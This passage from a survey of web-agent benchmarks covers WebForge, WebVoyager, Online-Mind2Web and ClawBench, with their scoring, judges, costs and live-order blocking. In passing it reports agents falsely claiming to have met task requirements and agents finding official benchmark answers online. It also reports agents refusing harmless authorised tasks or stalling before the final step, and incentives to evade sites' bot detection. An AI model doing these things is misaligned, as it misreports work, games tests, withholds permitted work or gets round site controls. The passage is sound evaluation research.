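The levels work as intended. The first four models are within about six points of each other at Level 1 but 27 points apart at Level 3, so the hard tasks distinguish strong models much better. The seven scales are less useful individually because the planner tends to raise several of them together. For example, a low score on tasks with complex images may be due to the long routes or difficult sums that go with them.

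Yuan and colleagues offer some evidence that the results apply to the real web. Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a GPT-5 model rank in the same order on an independent set of 100 hard browsing tasks. But three models would match a given order by chance one time in six, and a correct ranking would not show that the success rates also apply to the real web.

### Too few sites, and too clean

Critics say self-hosted tests contain too few sites. *WebArena* has six, *REAL* has 11, and WorkArena has a single platform. With so few, developers can prepare an agent for each one. *Surfer 2* added short instructions for each category of *WebArena* site and cites OpenAI's use of per-site prompts as a precedent. The guides in the audit by Gan and colleagues gave similar help, such as which menu leads to the list of bestsellers. An agent on an unfamiliar website has no such instructions, so scores obtained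 with them are poor predictors of its performance there.

WebForge deals with this criticism best because it has a separate site for nearly every task, but the sites are small. In the wedding search, only the correct venue out of five has a full set of pages. The other four lead to a notice that the content is unavailable, so an agent that picks the wrong venue finds out at once. On a real site, it could go on to book that venue.

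The second criticism, which Yuan and colleagues make of *WebArena*, is that its sites are too clean and so make agents look more robust than they are. *REAL* is also cleaner than the sites it copies, because the user is already logged in and Garg and colleagues deliberately removed CAPTCHAs and bot detection. But they let researchers add problems through settings in the start address, which can slow the site down, make the search for a driver fail or hide the labels that agents use to identify buttons. This is an advantage over live sites, where researchers can't trigger a failure at a chosen moment. The launch results give only one score per model, so they don't show how much these settings matter. *WAREX*, which adds faults to *WebArena* and *REAL*, reports significant drops in success.

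WebForge builds the disturbances in from the start, but Yuan and colleagues did not measure how these affect agents, which would have required running the same agents on the same sites with and without the pop-ups. Their comparison of pipeline stages measures only the share of generated tasks that pass validation. This share is 51.4% without the refinement agent or the second planning step, 59.5% with the refinement agent, and 74.1% with both. The refinement agent, which adds the disturbances, thus raises the pass rate, presumably because it also repairs broken sites.

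The disturbances in the wedding task look mild. The validation agent closed the pop-up with one click on a clearly marked button, and the site didn't show it again. The refinement agent also made the task easier by replacing the first version's error messages, which appeared in native browser alerts that many agents can't dismiss, with red text on the page. That makes the task fairer, but some real sites still use such alerts, and an agent that can't close them would get stuck there.

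Validation may remove other difficulties in the same way. The validation agent is given the solution, but it must still operate every control. In the wedding task, it typed the date in a format that the form parsed incorrectly, saw a venue price of $0 on the review page, and went back to re-enter the date. If it had failed to correct this, the pipeline would have rejected or reworked a task that a person could complete. Validation therefore favours controls that an existing agent can already handle, which are the least likely to expose a weakness in similar agents.

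It is hard to tell how much this matters, because the rejected tasks include broken ones, such as those with a wrong answer or a missing button. The pass rate was 71.7% at Level 1, 81.0% at Level 2 and 69.8% at Level 3, so the filter does not simply remove the hardest tasks. The remaining tasks also include 107 that no tested model completed without the solution. The filter rejected more consumer transactions (36%) than information searches (11%), and the transactions were also harder for the models. Weighting the seven areas equally to correct for this imbalance would change the average score by only about 0.2 points. The larger uncertainty is within each area, because the rejected bookings and checkouts may have had more awkward forms than the ones that were kept.

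## Live websites: scoring, shortcuts and change over time

The generated sites in *WebForge* mostly contain controls that an existing agent has already operated successfully. A public website can contain anything its owner chooses, and it may look different next month. Researchers who test agents on public websites can't check the outcome in a database, and often can't write down the right answer in advance.

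Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by having a person watch each live run, which is slow when a test has hundreds of tasks and many agents. Larger search and navigation tests use one of four other methods to score answers that change.

### Four ways to score answers that change

In *WebVoyager*, He, Yao and colleagues (2024) built 643 tasks on 15 popular sites, including Amazon, Booking.com and GitHub. They rewrote some tasks from *Mind2Web*, had GPT-4 Turbo generate more like them, and checked the results by hand. Only 22.3% of the tasks have a "golden" answer, one that they could list in full and that should stay correct in the short term. The others are open-ended, have too many correct answers to list, or depend on changing information such as flight prices. *WebVoyager* therefore uses GPT-4V to judge each run from the task, the agent's answer and screenshots.

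On 300 runs, this judge agreed with people 85.3% of the time when it was given every screenshot and 75.3% when it was given only the last one. It also rated the agent's success rate higher with all the screenshots (58.3%) than with one (47.7%).

Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues (2024), in *AssistantBench*, instead chose questions whose answers stay true. Their 214 tasks come from real needs, such as finding a gym near a certain place with early classes, and the answers are spread over 258 websites. About 43.5% of the tasks contain a date that fixes the answer for good, and another 15.4% should hold for several years. The remaining 41.1% are unlikely to change within a year but could change later. A program can then compare the agent's answer with a stored one. For numbers, the score is

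max{0, 1 − log₁₀(larger / smaller)}

so an agent that answers 500 when the right number is 1,000 gets 1 − log₁₀ 2 = 0.70. The cost of this method is that it rules out many ordinary requests. Yoran and colleagues had to leave out a question about whether cheap tickets were available for Billy Joel's concerts that year.

*WebCanvas* scores agents on key nodes, the intermediate states that every successful route must pass through. One task is to find top-rated upcoming adventure films on Rotten Tomatoes, and its key nodes are the page of upcoming films, the adventure filter and the sort order. The agent can reach the page from the site's home page or a search engine, and can apply the filter before or after sorting. A program usually checks a key node using the page's URL, because a redesign is less likely to change a page's URL than its buttons.

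Mind2Web-Live, the test built this way, has 542 tasks, 104 of them in the test set, with an average of 4.5 key nodes per task. GPT-4 reached 48.8% of the key nodes but completed only 23.1% of the tasks. In 58 of the 104 test tasks, an agent can reach the last key node without having completed the task, so checking that node alone would not have been enough. Key nodes allow far more routes than a recorded sequence of clicks does, but a person still has to foresee what all good routes have in common. If a key node required the sort menu on a truck rental site, and the site later added a "cheapest first" link to its home page, an agent that used the link would be marked as failing.

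Xue and colleagues rely on a model judge for their test, Online-Mind2Web. They promise to replace any task that becomes outdated or impossible with a new one of similar difficulty. This keeps the test usable, but scores from different years may then be based on slightly different sets of tasks.

### How quickly tasks go out of date

Two studies measured content drift by rechecking tasks from *Mind2Web*, a dataset from 2023. *WebCanvas* re-examined 780 tasks about a year later and found that 96 (12%) had completely expired. Xue and colleagues sampled 650 about two years after the release and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference routes.

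Elapsed time explains only part of the difference. Before drawing its sample, *WebCanvas* excluded tasks that mentioned specific dates or times. Those tasks are the most likely to expire, so its 12% is probably too low for web tasks in general. The 47% fairly measures how badly the old recordings now match the real sites, but it overstates how many tasks would fail in a live test, because it includes tasks that an agent can still complete by a different route.

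Repairs give another estimate. *WebCanvas* periodically replays its stored routes to find those that no longer work, and it fixed 18 tasks in three months. That is 3.3% of 542 tasks, or about 13% a year, close to its first figure. Each repair took about half as much human work as annotating a new task.

### The Online-Mind2Web study

Online-Mind2Web contains 300 tasks on 136 websites. Xue and colleagues took 167 from *Mind2Web* unchanged, rewrote another 24, took 34 from Mind2Web-Live and wrote 75 new ones for sites with heavy traffic. They graded difficulty by the number of steps a human annotator needed. The benchmark has 83 easy tasks (up to five steps), 143 medium tasks (six to ten) and 74 hard tasks (eleven or more).

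Xue and colleagues also removed tasks that were ambiguous, impossible or on sites with strong bot protection. WebVoyager likewise leaves out sites that require a login or a CAPTCHA. Scores on either test are therefore weak evidence of how agents would perform on the sites that try hardest to keep automated visitors out. Xue and colleagues started each agent on a given page and told it not to use Google Search, because they wanted to measure how well agents find their way around a website.

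People scored every run by the six agents tested. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. SeeAct (30.7%), Browser Use (30.0%), Claude Computer Use 3.5 (29.0%) and Agent-E (28.0%) were within three points of each other. SeeAct, which dates from early 2024, did about as well as several newer agents.

The agents were not all allowed the same number of steps. SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E were limited to 25 steps and Claude Computer Use 3.7 to 50, while Operator's runs often exceeded 100 screenshots. When it succeeded, Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as the human annotator, and some difficult tasks took it up to 44 minutes. Part of its lead may come from this extra time. More steps would probably have helped the other agents less than this difference suggests, because they often repeated the same action or got stuck at a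 dead end.

Success rates fell steeply as tasks got longer. Averaged over the six agents, they dropped by 31.6 points from easy to medium tasks and by a further 15.4 points from medium to hard. Of Operator's errors, 57.7% involved filters and sorting, such as setting the wrong price range or not setting one at all, and 19.6% were navigation errors.

### Explaining the gap with WebVoyager

These scores surprised many people because companies had reported much higher ones on WebVoyager, including 89% for Browser Use and 87% for Operator. The two tests differ in their tasks, sites, permitted shortcuts and judges. No experiment has varied these one at a time, but it is still possible to put bounds on the size of some of their effects.

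Browser Use had removed 55 tasks that it considered impossible. If all of them counted as failures, its score would fall from 89% to about 81%, so removing tasks explains at most eight points of the 59-point gap.

The judge could explain more of the gap in scores. Xue and colleagues used WebVoyager's judging method, with GPT-4o as the judge, on Browser Use's Online-Mind2Web runs, and the judge agreed with people on 71.3% of them. Even if every disagreement were a failure that the judge marked as a success, the agent's score would have risen only from 30% to about 59%. Assuming the judge is no less accurate on WebVoyager's own tasks, over 20 points of the gap must come from something else.

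People scored Agent-E on both tests, so its results don't depend on an automatic judge. It completed 73.2% of all 643 WebVoyager tasks but 28.0% of Online-Mind2Web tasks. The 45-point difference must come from the tasks, the sites, the rules, the scorers' standards, or changes in the agent.

Easier tasks are probably a large part of it. Xue and colleagues built a simple search agent that writes a Google query, opens one of the results and looks for the answer there, without otherwise using the website. They scored it by hand on 100 tasks from each test, and it solved 51% of the WebVoyager tasks and 22% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks. Since the agent and the scoring method were the same, this difference is due to the tasks and sites.

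On Online-Mind2Web, the search agent solved nearly 50% of the easy tasks, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones. By this measure, an average WebVoyager task is about as hard as an easy Online-Mind2Web task. Operator's scores fit this comparison well, since it completed 83.1% of the easy tasks and a reported 87% of WebVoyager. Agent-E's scores fit less well. It completed 49.4% of the easy tasks, according to Steel's leaderboard page *Online-Mind2Web*, 24 points below its WebVoyager score. The ban on Google Search may explain part of this gap, but nobody has run the same agent with and without the ban.

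The choice of sites also affects scores, though this effect is the hardest to estimate. On a revised version of WebVoyager, Operator's success rate ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's website. Because WebVoyager has only 15 sites, swapping two or three could noticeably change the average. Online-Mind2Web has about two tasks per site, so no single site has much effect on its average.

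### How far to trust a model judge

Xue and colleagues' judge, WebJudge, first lists the task's requirements. It then selects the screenshots that it rates at least 3 out of 5 for relevance, so that a long run doesn't overwhelm it with images, and reaches a verdict from these and the list of actions. WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer, because agents often claimed to have met requirements that they had not, and WebVoyager's method tended to treat these claims as true. An agent could therefore find the right price, report a different one to the user and still pass.

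The table compares people's verdicts with those of two judging methods, both using the model o4-mini. Agreement is the share of runs on which the method and the people reached the same verdict.

| Agent | Success rate (people) | Success rate (WebJudge) | Agreement, WebJudge | Agreement, WebVoyager's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 83.7% | 78.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 82.3% | 74.3% |
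| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 85.3% | not tested |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 89.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 87.0% | 81.7% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 86.3% | 80.3% |

WebJudge's average agreement of 85.7% with people is less impressive than it sounds, because most of these agents failed about 70% of their tasks. A judge that marked every run a failure would agree with people about 70% of the time on those agents. Across all six agents, always giving the more common verdict would produce 67% agreement. WebJudge is clearly better than that, but it still disagrees with people on about one run in seven.

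WebJudge's success rates are more accurate than its individual verdicts, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. For SeeAct, its verdicts differed from human ones on about 44 of the 300 runs, yet its success rate was off by less than one point. For Claude Computer Use 3.7, however, its success rate was nine points too low. WebJudge is accurate enough to distinguish an agent at 30% from one at 60%, but not to rank the bottom four agents.

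The judge's instructions also limit the routes an agent can take. An agent that has to find items under $50 fails if it sets the filter to under $25, even if the item it picks costs $20. An agent that types all the requirements into a search box can also fail, because a search doesn't guarantee that every result meets them. These rules make verdicts more consistent, but some users would be happy with runs that WebJudge rejects. One lenient rule counts a run as a success if the agent sets everything correctly and the site has no matching item. This protects the score against some content drift.

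Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical of model judges in *BrowserArena*. On their platform, a user submits any task, two agents attempt it on the live web, and the user votes for the better run, so no one has to know the right answer in advance. They collected 109 comparisons and gave 25 of the tasks to model judges. GPT-4o agreed with the users' votes 68% of the time and o4-mini 58%. Oddly, GPT-4o did better (79%) when it saw the written log of the run without the animated screenshots.

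Anupam and colleagues' own figures leave some doubt about their conclusion that there is a sizeable gap between models and people. When they asked new people to vote on the same runs, the majority matched the original user only 63.2% of the time, below GPT-4o's 68%. The new voters matched perfectly once ties were removed, but the figures for the model judges include ties. The 68% doesn't contradict WebJudge's 86%, because choosing the better of two runs is a different question from whether one run succeeded. It does suggest that for open-ended tasks, much of the disagreement comes from the question rather than the judge.

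Judges can also favour agents built on their own model. In a test by He and colleagues, GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o each judged three versions of the same agent, one built on each model. Every judge gave its highest score to the version built on its own model. The clearest case was Claude 3 Opus, which gave its own version 61.6%, while the other two judges gave that version 52.8% and 55.4%. Xue and colleagues think this matters less for WebJudge because it relies mainly on website screenshots rather than text written by a model.

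### Repeating a live run

A score on a live test also depends on when, where and under what rules the test was run. *Emergence WebVoyager* examined published WebVoyager results and found that hardly any two came from the same procedure. The table shows some of these results.

| Agent | Tasks used | Judge | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 643 | One person per task | 73.2% |
| Convergence | 640 | Model, then a full human check | 82% |
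| Project Mariner | Unknown number removed | Three people per task | 83.5% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | Model | 85.8% |
| Operator | Unknown number removed | Not disclosed | 87% |
| Browser Use | 588 | Model, with human review of the runs it did not pass | 89% |

Browser Use's procedure could only raise its score, because nobody reviewed the runs that the model had marked as successful. Skyvern changed the wording of some tasks. One asked for a chocolate chip cookie recipe rated five stars, and Skyvern lowered the rating to 4.5, which is much easier to find.

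Later runs differ in other ways. *Surfer 2* used 590 tasks, moved the Google searches to Bing, changed its network address repeatedly to avoid being blocked, and replaced the original GPT-4V judge with three votes by GPT-4o. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) also switched to GPT-4o, because GPT-4V is no longer available. When He and colleagues gave the same runs of their GPT-4V agent to both judges, GPT-4V passed 57.1% and GPT-4o passed 63.0%. An agent tested today may therefore score several points higher than one from early 2024 without being any better.

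Dates cause a similar problem. More than 75 WebVoyager tasks name a fixed date, such as a hotel stay in January 2024. Everyone who runs them now has to pick new dates, and a date eight months away takes more clicks in a calendar than one next week. Websites also vary by location. ESPN may show or hide whole sports depending on the visitor's country, and European visitors often have to respond to a cookie notice first. *WebCanvas* also found that location affected results and recommends running every test from the United States with the same browser and operating system.

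*Emergence WebVoyager* proposes a revised test of 535 tasks with stricter rules:

- A script fills in dates relative to the day of the test, such as a stay that starts in 20 days.
- Every task names the website to use, and an answer from any other site counts as a failure.
- A person may step in only to solve a CAPTCHA on a site that the task needs.
- The agent gets another attempt only if something outside its control went wrong, such as a site being down.
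- Two people score each run against written criteria.

The two people agreed on 95.9% of verdicts, so the criteria seem to work. Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks on this version, 18 points below OpenAI's figure. The revision also replaced easy questions with harder ones, so the gap doesn't measure how much the original rules inflated the score.

The rule about naming a website makes results easier to compare, but it deserves some scepticism because it gives the agent less freedom in how it completes a task. *Emergence WebVoyager* defends the rule by pointing to companies that allow their agents to visit only approved sites. But someone who just wants a lasagne recipe would hardly mind which site it came from, and one advantage of a live test is that the agent can leave a site that isn't helping.

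### Answers an agent can remember or look up

If the right answer to a task never changes, a model may be able to give it from its training data. In 2024, Yoran and colleagues gave their tasks to GPT-4 Turbo without web access. It scored 22.2%, compared with 4.1% for SeeAct and 11.1% for their own improved agent, both of which used the same model with a browser. Most of GPT-4 Turbo's 22.2% was partial credit for near misses, and it gave the exact answer to only 8.3% of the questions. It also answered almost every question, while the agents often stopped without answering.

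WebVoyager has the same weakness to a smaller degree. *Emergence WebVoyager* estimates that about 15% of its tasks ask for well-known facts, such as the world record for the men's 100 metres. An agent can answer these from memory or with a single search.

An agent with access to the whole web can also find a test's official answers. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran many agents on nine tests and used a language model to search the logs for suspicious behaviour. On AssistantBench, they found eight cases of an agent coming across the official answer, either in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face or in a research paper. These were few among so many runs, but scoring based only on the answer would have counted them as successes.

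Online-Mind2Web is less exposed because WebJudge needs no stored answers. But some companies now publish full records of their runs so that others can check them, and an agent could in principle find a successful run of its own task in those records.

### What a live run costs

Kapoor and colleagues found that Online-Mind2Web was the most expensive of their nine tests, averaging more than $450 per full run. The cheapest, a test of scientific data analysis, averaged $13. They left out Claude Opus 4.1 because they estimated testing it would cost about $20,000.

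Higher spending did not reliably produce better results. SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171 and Browser Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, or more than $5 per task, but their success rates differed by two percentage points. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Online Mind2Web* page lists SeeAct with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 26.7% for $5.03, less than two cents per task, and a run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 28.3% for $292.

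These prices are from 2025, and costs have probably fallen since. Nekuda's *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026) reports that 2,352 agent runs on what it describes as real websites cost about $176 in August 2026, or 7.5 cents each. The tasks are different, so the comparison is rough.

Live results vary from one run to the next because both the agent and the sites vary. Repeating each task several times would average out some of this variation, but a run costs $450, so many researchers test an agent only once. With 300 tasks, a single run has a margin of error of five or six percentage points either way for an agent with a success rate near 50%, not counting errors by the judge.

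### Scores in 2026

By April 2026, the highest published score on Online-Mind2Web was 97%, from Browser Use, whose agent had scored 30% a year earlier. The table gives the leading scores listed in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research* by Müller, a co-founder of Browser Use.

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Browser Use Cloud | 97% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI's own harness | 93% |
| UI-TARS-2 | 88% |
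| Agent Browser Protocol with Claude Opus 4.6 | 86% |
| OpenAGI Lux | 84% |
| TinyFish | 81% |
| Operator (2025) | 61% |

Agents have clearly improved a great deal, but the table can't show which is best. Browser Use scored its runs with a new judge it built. OpenAI used a different judge and did not publish its harness or per-task results. Steel warns that the two scores are not directly comparable. It also lists Agent Browser Protocol at 90.5% and TinyFish at 90%, well above Müller's figures for the same agents.

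Müller has a reasonable argument for changing the judge. The biggest improvement came from turning the harness into a coding agent, which can write Python to extract information from a page's HTML instead of only clicking and scrolling. This information may never appear in a screenshot, so a judge that relies on screenshots would treat it as invented. Müller reports aligning the new judge with human verdicts but doesn't say how often the two agree. Without that figure, the 97% is hard to compare with the 30%, which was based on human judgments.

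To its credit, Browser Use kept all 300 tasks, but its result is slightly puzzling. If tasks expire at the 12% a year that *WebCanvas* found, about 36 of the 300 should have become impossible by spring 2026, but the agent failed only nine. Perhaps Xue and colleagues had already replaced the expired tasks, popular sites change more slowly, or the judge gives credit for a sensible attempt at a task that no longer has an answer.

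Another concern is overfitting, because Browser Use improved its agent with an automated loop in which a coding agent repeatedly ran tests, studied the failures and rewrote the harness. Müller says the loop used only training tasks, and that most of the work of merging its changes was rejecting fixes that suited a single task. This should limit overfitting, though the company still chose which version to publish.

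WebVoyager scores have little room left to improve. Wizwand's page of published results, *Browser Use on WebVoyager*, lists an agent based on GPT-5 at 90.6% in April 2026. Google had already reported 90.5% for an earlier version of Project Mariner that explored several routes per task. Differences of a few points between such scores don't mean much, since the reports differ in which tasks they drop and how they judge the rest. Steel, for example, lists the agent Notte at 86.2% by its developers' count and 79.0% when a language model judged its runs.

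## Live purchases, forms and bookings

Most tasks in WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web ask an agent to find something, so researchers can rerun a task if the agent gets it wrong. But an agent that successfully rents a truck leaves a real reservation behind. The company holds the truck for a customer who doesn't exist, and the researchers have no saved copy of the site to restore. A test order makes a restaurant cook a meal, and a test review misleads whoever reads it. The damage grows with every model tested, and if the first model reserves the last truck, the second can't complete the task.

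Earlier tests mostly avoided the problem. Zheng and colleagues barred final submissions in their live runs, and *REAL* lets agents book freely because its sites are replicas. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents work on the real site up to the last click, then blocks the request that would place the order. Its 153 tasks cover 144 live platforms and 15 areas of everyday life, including shopping, travel, job applications and pet care.

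### One order, step by step

The first task is to order one Pad Thai on Uber Eats for delivery to the customer's home, with the note "no peanuts". The project's software page, NAIL Group's *ClawBench* (2026), describes a successful run:

1. The agent opens Uber Eats and reads the home address of Alex Green, an invented customer, from a file.
2. It enters the address, searches for Pad Thai and picks a restaurant that delivers there.
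3. It opens the dish, types "no peanuts" in the instructions field and adds one portion to the basket.
4. It goes to the checkout and signs in with a disposable email address if the site asks.
5. It presses "Place Order", and the browser issues a POST request, a type that sends data to a server.
6. Monitoring software recognises this as the final request, saves its contents and blocks it.

An annotator first completes the task in the same browser set-up to find out which request to block. This run also serves as a reference for scoring, although the agent doesn't have to follow the same route. For every run, the software records a video, screenshots, the network traffic, the agent's messages, and each of its clicks and keystrokes. A model judge then checks whether the agent reached the last step of the checkout with exactly one Pad Thai, the right address and the note.

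In the released version of the test, however, step 6 probably doesn't happen for this order. The task list on Hugging Face describes the request to block with a placeholder that no real request can match, and it does the same for orders on Instacart and Booking.com. The project's FAQ, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *ClawBench*, explains that tasks behind a payment wall use this placeholder and that the session then runs until the time limit. The order presumably fails because Alex Green's credit card is fake, but Uber Eats may still receive the attempt to pay.

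The block does work on tasks that need no payment. In one, the agent has to create a poll on the scheduling site Doodle with four possible meeting times. The model Qwen 3.5 switched the calendar to month view, chose four dates, typed the times and created an account. When it submitted the poll, the software caught the request. The run took about four and a half minutes.

### What a single block can't cover

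The method assumes that only one request has an irreversible effect. Zhang and colleagues tested this by examining 177,687 other requests that could have changed something on a server. Nearly all were for advertising and tracking, routine bot checks or ordinary page data. Only 464 contained words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment", and a manual inspection found none that completed an irreversible action.

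Some smaller traces remain. The Doodle run created an account before the block took effect. Because every run gets a new email address, a test of many models presumably leaves many abandoned accounts.

Tasks that require several changes are harder to test this way, because the software stops the agent as soon as it blocks a request. One task is to create a board on the planning site Trello with three lists and five cards. The blocked request appears to be the one that creates the board, so the agent would never get to add a list. Another task is to create a Goodreads shelf with ten books, and the block seems to apply to the first book. The judge has to excuse the steps the agent had no chance to attempt, so a pass on such a task may cover only the first few steps.

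Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks whose effects they couldn't control through a single final request, such as those with several irreversible steps. They also excluded tasks that require an identity check or a code sent to a phone, sites restricted to certain countries, and paid subscriptions, although one remaining task is to buy an annual membership of the fitness app Jefit. A person's real errands include many of these things, and an agent would often need the person's help with them. The score therefore probably overstates how many everyday errands an agent could finish alone.

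### Judging an order that never arrives

The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives the task, both recordings and the contents of the blocked request, if there is one. The software blocked a final request in only 111 of the eight models' 1,224 runs. The judge passed about 215 runs, so at least about 104 passed without a blocked request. Some of these were presumably paid orders with the placeholder. Others may have stopped at a phone check, which the judge accepts if everything before it was right.

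A blocked request doesn't prove success either. In one run, Sonnet 4.6 was buying skincare products from Soko Glam when the checkout page sent a request with empty address fields. The request matched the pattern, but the agent hadn't placed the order, so the judge correctly failed the run.

Zhang and colleagues compared the judge with a human reviewer on all 153 runs of each of two models. The judge and reviewer agreed on 93.5% of Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. For GPT-5.4, they agreed only on failures. The judge passed 10 runs and the reviewer passed 13, and they disagreed on 23, the sum of the two, so they never passed the same run. Marking every GPT-5.4 run as a failure would have matched the reviewer 91.5% of the time.

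The judge and the reviewer agreed far more closely on Sonnet 4.6. The judge passed 51 runs and the reviewer passed 53, with 47 passed by both. The reviewer's score for Sonnet 4.6 was slightly higher than the judge's, so there is no sign that the judge favoured its own model. GPT-5.4's overall score is about right only because the judge's errors nearly cancelled out, so its recorded successes are a poor guide to which tasks it can do.

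### The first results and a second harness

All eight models ran in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness, with a 30-minute limit per task. The last row is for the people who recorded the reference runs.

| Model | Tasks completed | Cost per task | Median length of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | $7.51 | 10 minutes |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | $1.02 | 10 minutes |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | $0.64 | 29 minutes |
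| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | $1.55 | 12 minutes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | $1.68 | 10 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | $3.34 | 16 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | $1.91 | 3 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | $0.11 | 8 minutes |
| People | reference runs | not applicable | 4 minutes |

The eight models all failed the same 68 tasks (44.4%), and no task was completed by all eight. People had finished every task in the same kind of browser, so the tasks were possible, at least on the day of the recording.

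Zhang and colleagues conclude that strong results on existing tests don't carry over to live tasks like these. The low scores support this, but the ranking of the models suggests that the harness also had a large effect. GPT-5.4 scored 93% on Online-Mind2Web in OpenAI's own harness. The best agent in *WebArena-Pro* used Gemini 3.1 Pro, but here that model completed about half as many tasks as Gemini 3 Flash. In at least half of GPT-5.4's runs, the browser sent no request, so the model never opened the website and those runs don't measure how well it can use one.

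Later runs support this explanation. NAIL Group lists scores on the same 153 tasks with another harness, Hermes:

| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 25.5% |

The new harness added almost 24 points to Sonnet 4.6's score and nearly quadrupled GPT-5.4's. The sites may also have changed between the runs, but that is unlikely to explain gains this large. The three models run in both harnesses kept their order, but the gap between Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 shrank from 12 points to under five, too small to rank them reliably on 153 tasks. NAIL Group's page still lists 33.3% as the top score to date, although its own table includes a higher one.

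The project has since added a second set of 130 tasks on 63 platforms. TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench*, the public leaderboard, explains that scoring now has two stages. A program first checks whether the agent sent the right kind of final request, and a model judge then decides whether its contents fulfil the instruction. The leading scores that NAIL Group lists, all with Hermes, date from May 2026:

| Model | Right kind of request | Contents accepted, lenient judge | Contents accepted, strict judge |
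|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.6% | 44.6% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 35.4% | 18.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 48.5% | 34.6% | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.9% | 33.9% | 12.3% |

The first stage corrects a weakness of the original scoring, because a run can no longer pass without a blocked request. But the result still depends heavily on the choice of judge. The lenient judge accepts a request unless it contradicts the instruction, while the strict one rejects anything ambiguous. Many requests are presumably ambiguous because they identify a restaurant or a flight only by a code. The true success rate for Opus 4.7 probably lies between 25% and 45%, a wide range for a test meant to show whether an agent can be trusted with an order.

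In OpenClaw, GLM-5.1 failed all 130 tasks without sending any matching requests. This looks more like a technical fault than a measure of the model's ability. Newer models released since May probably score higher.

### Why runs ended without an order

In the first results, similar scores often had different causes. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stopped acting in 131 of its 153 runs, and the software ended each after five idle minutes. GLM-5 reached the 30-minute limit in 69 runs. Its successful runs took a median of 18 minutes, so a longer limit might have raised its score. GPT-5.4 ended 85 runs itself. Zhang and colleagues report that some agents refused harmless tasks on safety grounds, even though the instructions said that the user had authorised every step. They don't say how many of the early exits were refusals.

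Two models failed at the Doodle poll's calendar in different ways. GPT-5.4 tried about a dozen times to control it with scripts, then gave up and offered to use another scheduling site. Gemini 3 Flash sent a command that the harness rejected, then repeated it with small changes until the session ended, getting the same error message in 125 of its 163 turns.

Zhang and colleagues also read 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failed runs and labelled the causes, sometimes giving one run more than one label:

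| Cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| The site blocked automated visitors | 8 |
| The agent stopped before submitting | 7 |
| The agent got stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| The agent chose the wrong version of a product | 4 |
| The agent repeated actions on a changing page | 3 |
| The agent invented information | 2 |

They emphasize the second cause, which they call last-mile hesitation. Six of the eight models had many failures at the final confirmation page, where the agent had done nearly everything but didn't press the button. This may be a sensible habit from training, since a wrong order is worse than no order, or it may be a failure to finish. Counting where the runs ended can't distinguish the two.

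The main example of hesitation in *ClawBench*, the Soko Glam purchase, is doubtful. Sonnet 4.6 had put both products in the basket and was typing the street address when the run ended. *ClawBench* calls this a failure of commitment. But the run lasted only 173 seconds, too short to reach either the idle limit or the time limit, and it broke off in the middle of a word. The checkout page had sent the request that matched the pattern, and the software is supposed to stop the agent at that point. The test itself may well have ended a run that was going correctly.

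The wrong-product label also depends on a strict reading of the instructions. In a DoorDash order, the agent chose one box of 20 McNuggets instead of two boxes of ten, and the judge counted this against it. The task list asks for two boxes of ten, but the paper's account of the run gives the instruction as one box of 20. The run would have failed anyway because the agent didn't complete the checkout.

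### When a site turns the agent away

The most common cause of failure in that sample, a site that blocks automated visitors, is hard to classify. A blocked run is a failure for the user, because the order wasn't placed. But it is weak evidence about the model's ability to use the ordering page, since the agent had no chance to try.

*ClawBench* scores runs from the user's point of view, but not consistently. If a site shows a CAPTCHA, the agent is expected to attempt it, and the run fails if the agent doesn't solve it. But if the site requires a phone number for verification, the agent passes as long as it completed everything up to that point, even though in both cases the site requires proof that the agent can't provide.

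If blocking caused 8 in 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failures, as it did in the sample, it would account for about 31 of the model's 102 failures. Leaving those runs out would raise its score from 33% to about 42%. The estimate is uncertain because the sample is small and may not be representative, but it suggests that most of the failures had other causes.

Leaving out blocked runs can mean that models are scored on different tasks, because a model that gives up early may never reach the page where a site checks its visitors. Whether a site blocks an agent can also depend on the day, the agent's location or the account it uses, so the same agent's score can change. Online-Mind2Web avoids most of these problems by excluding strongly protected sites.

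Counting every refusal as a failure also gives developers a questionable incentive. Making an agent harder to recognise as a program could raise its score without making it any better at ordering food. *ClawBench*'s terms state that the test isn't meant for bypassing access controls, but its scoring rule fails agents that don't get past them.

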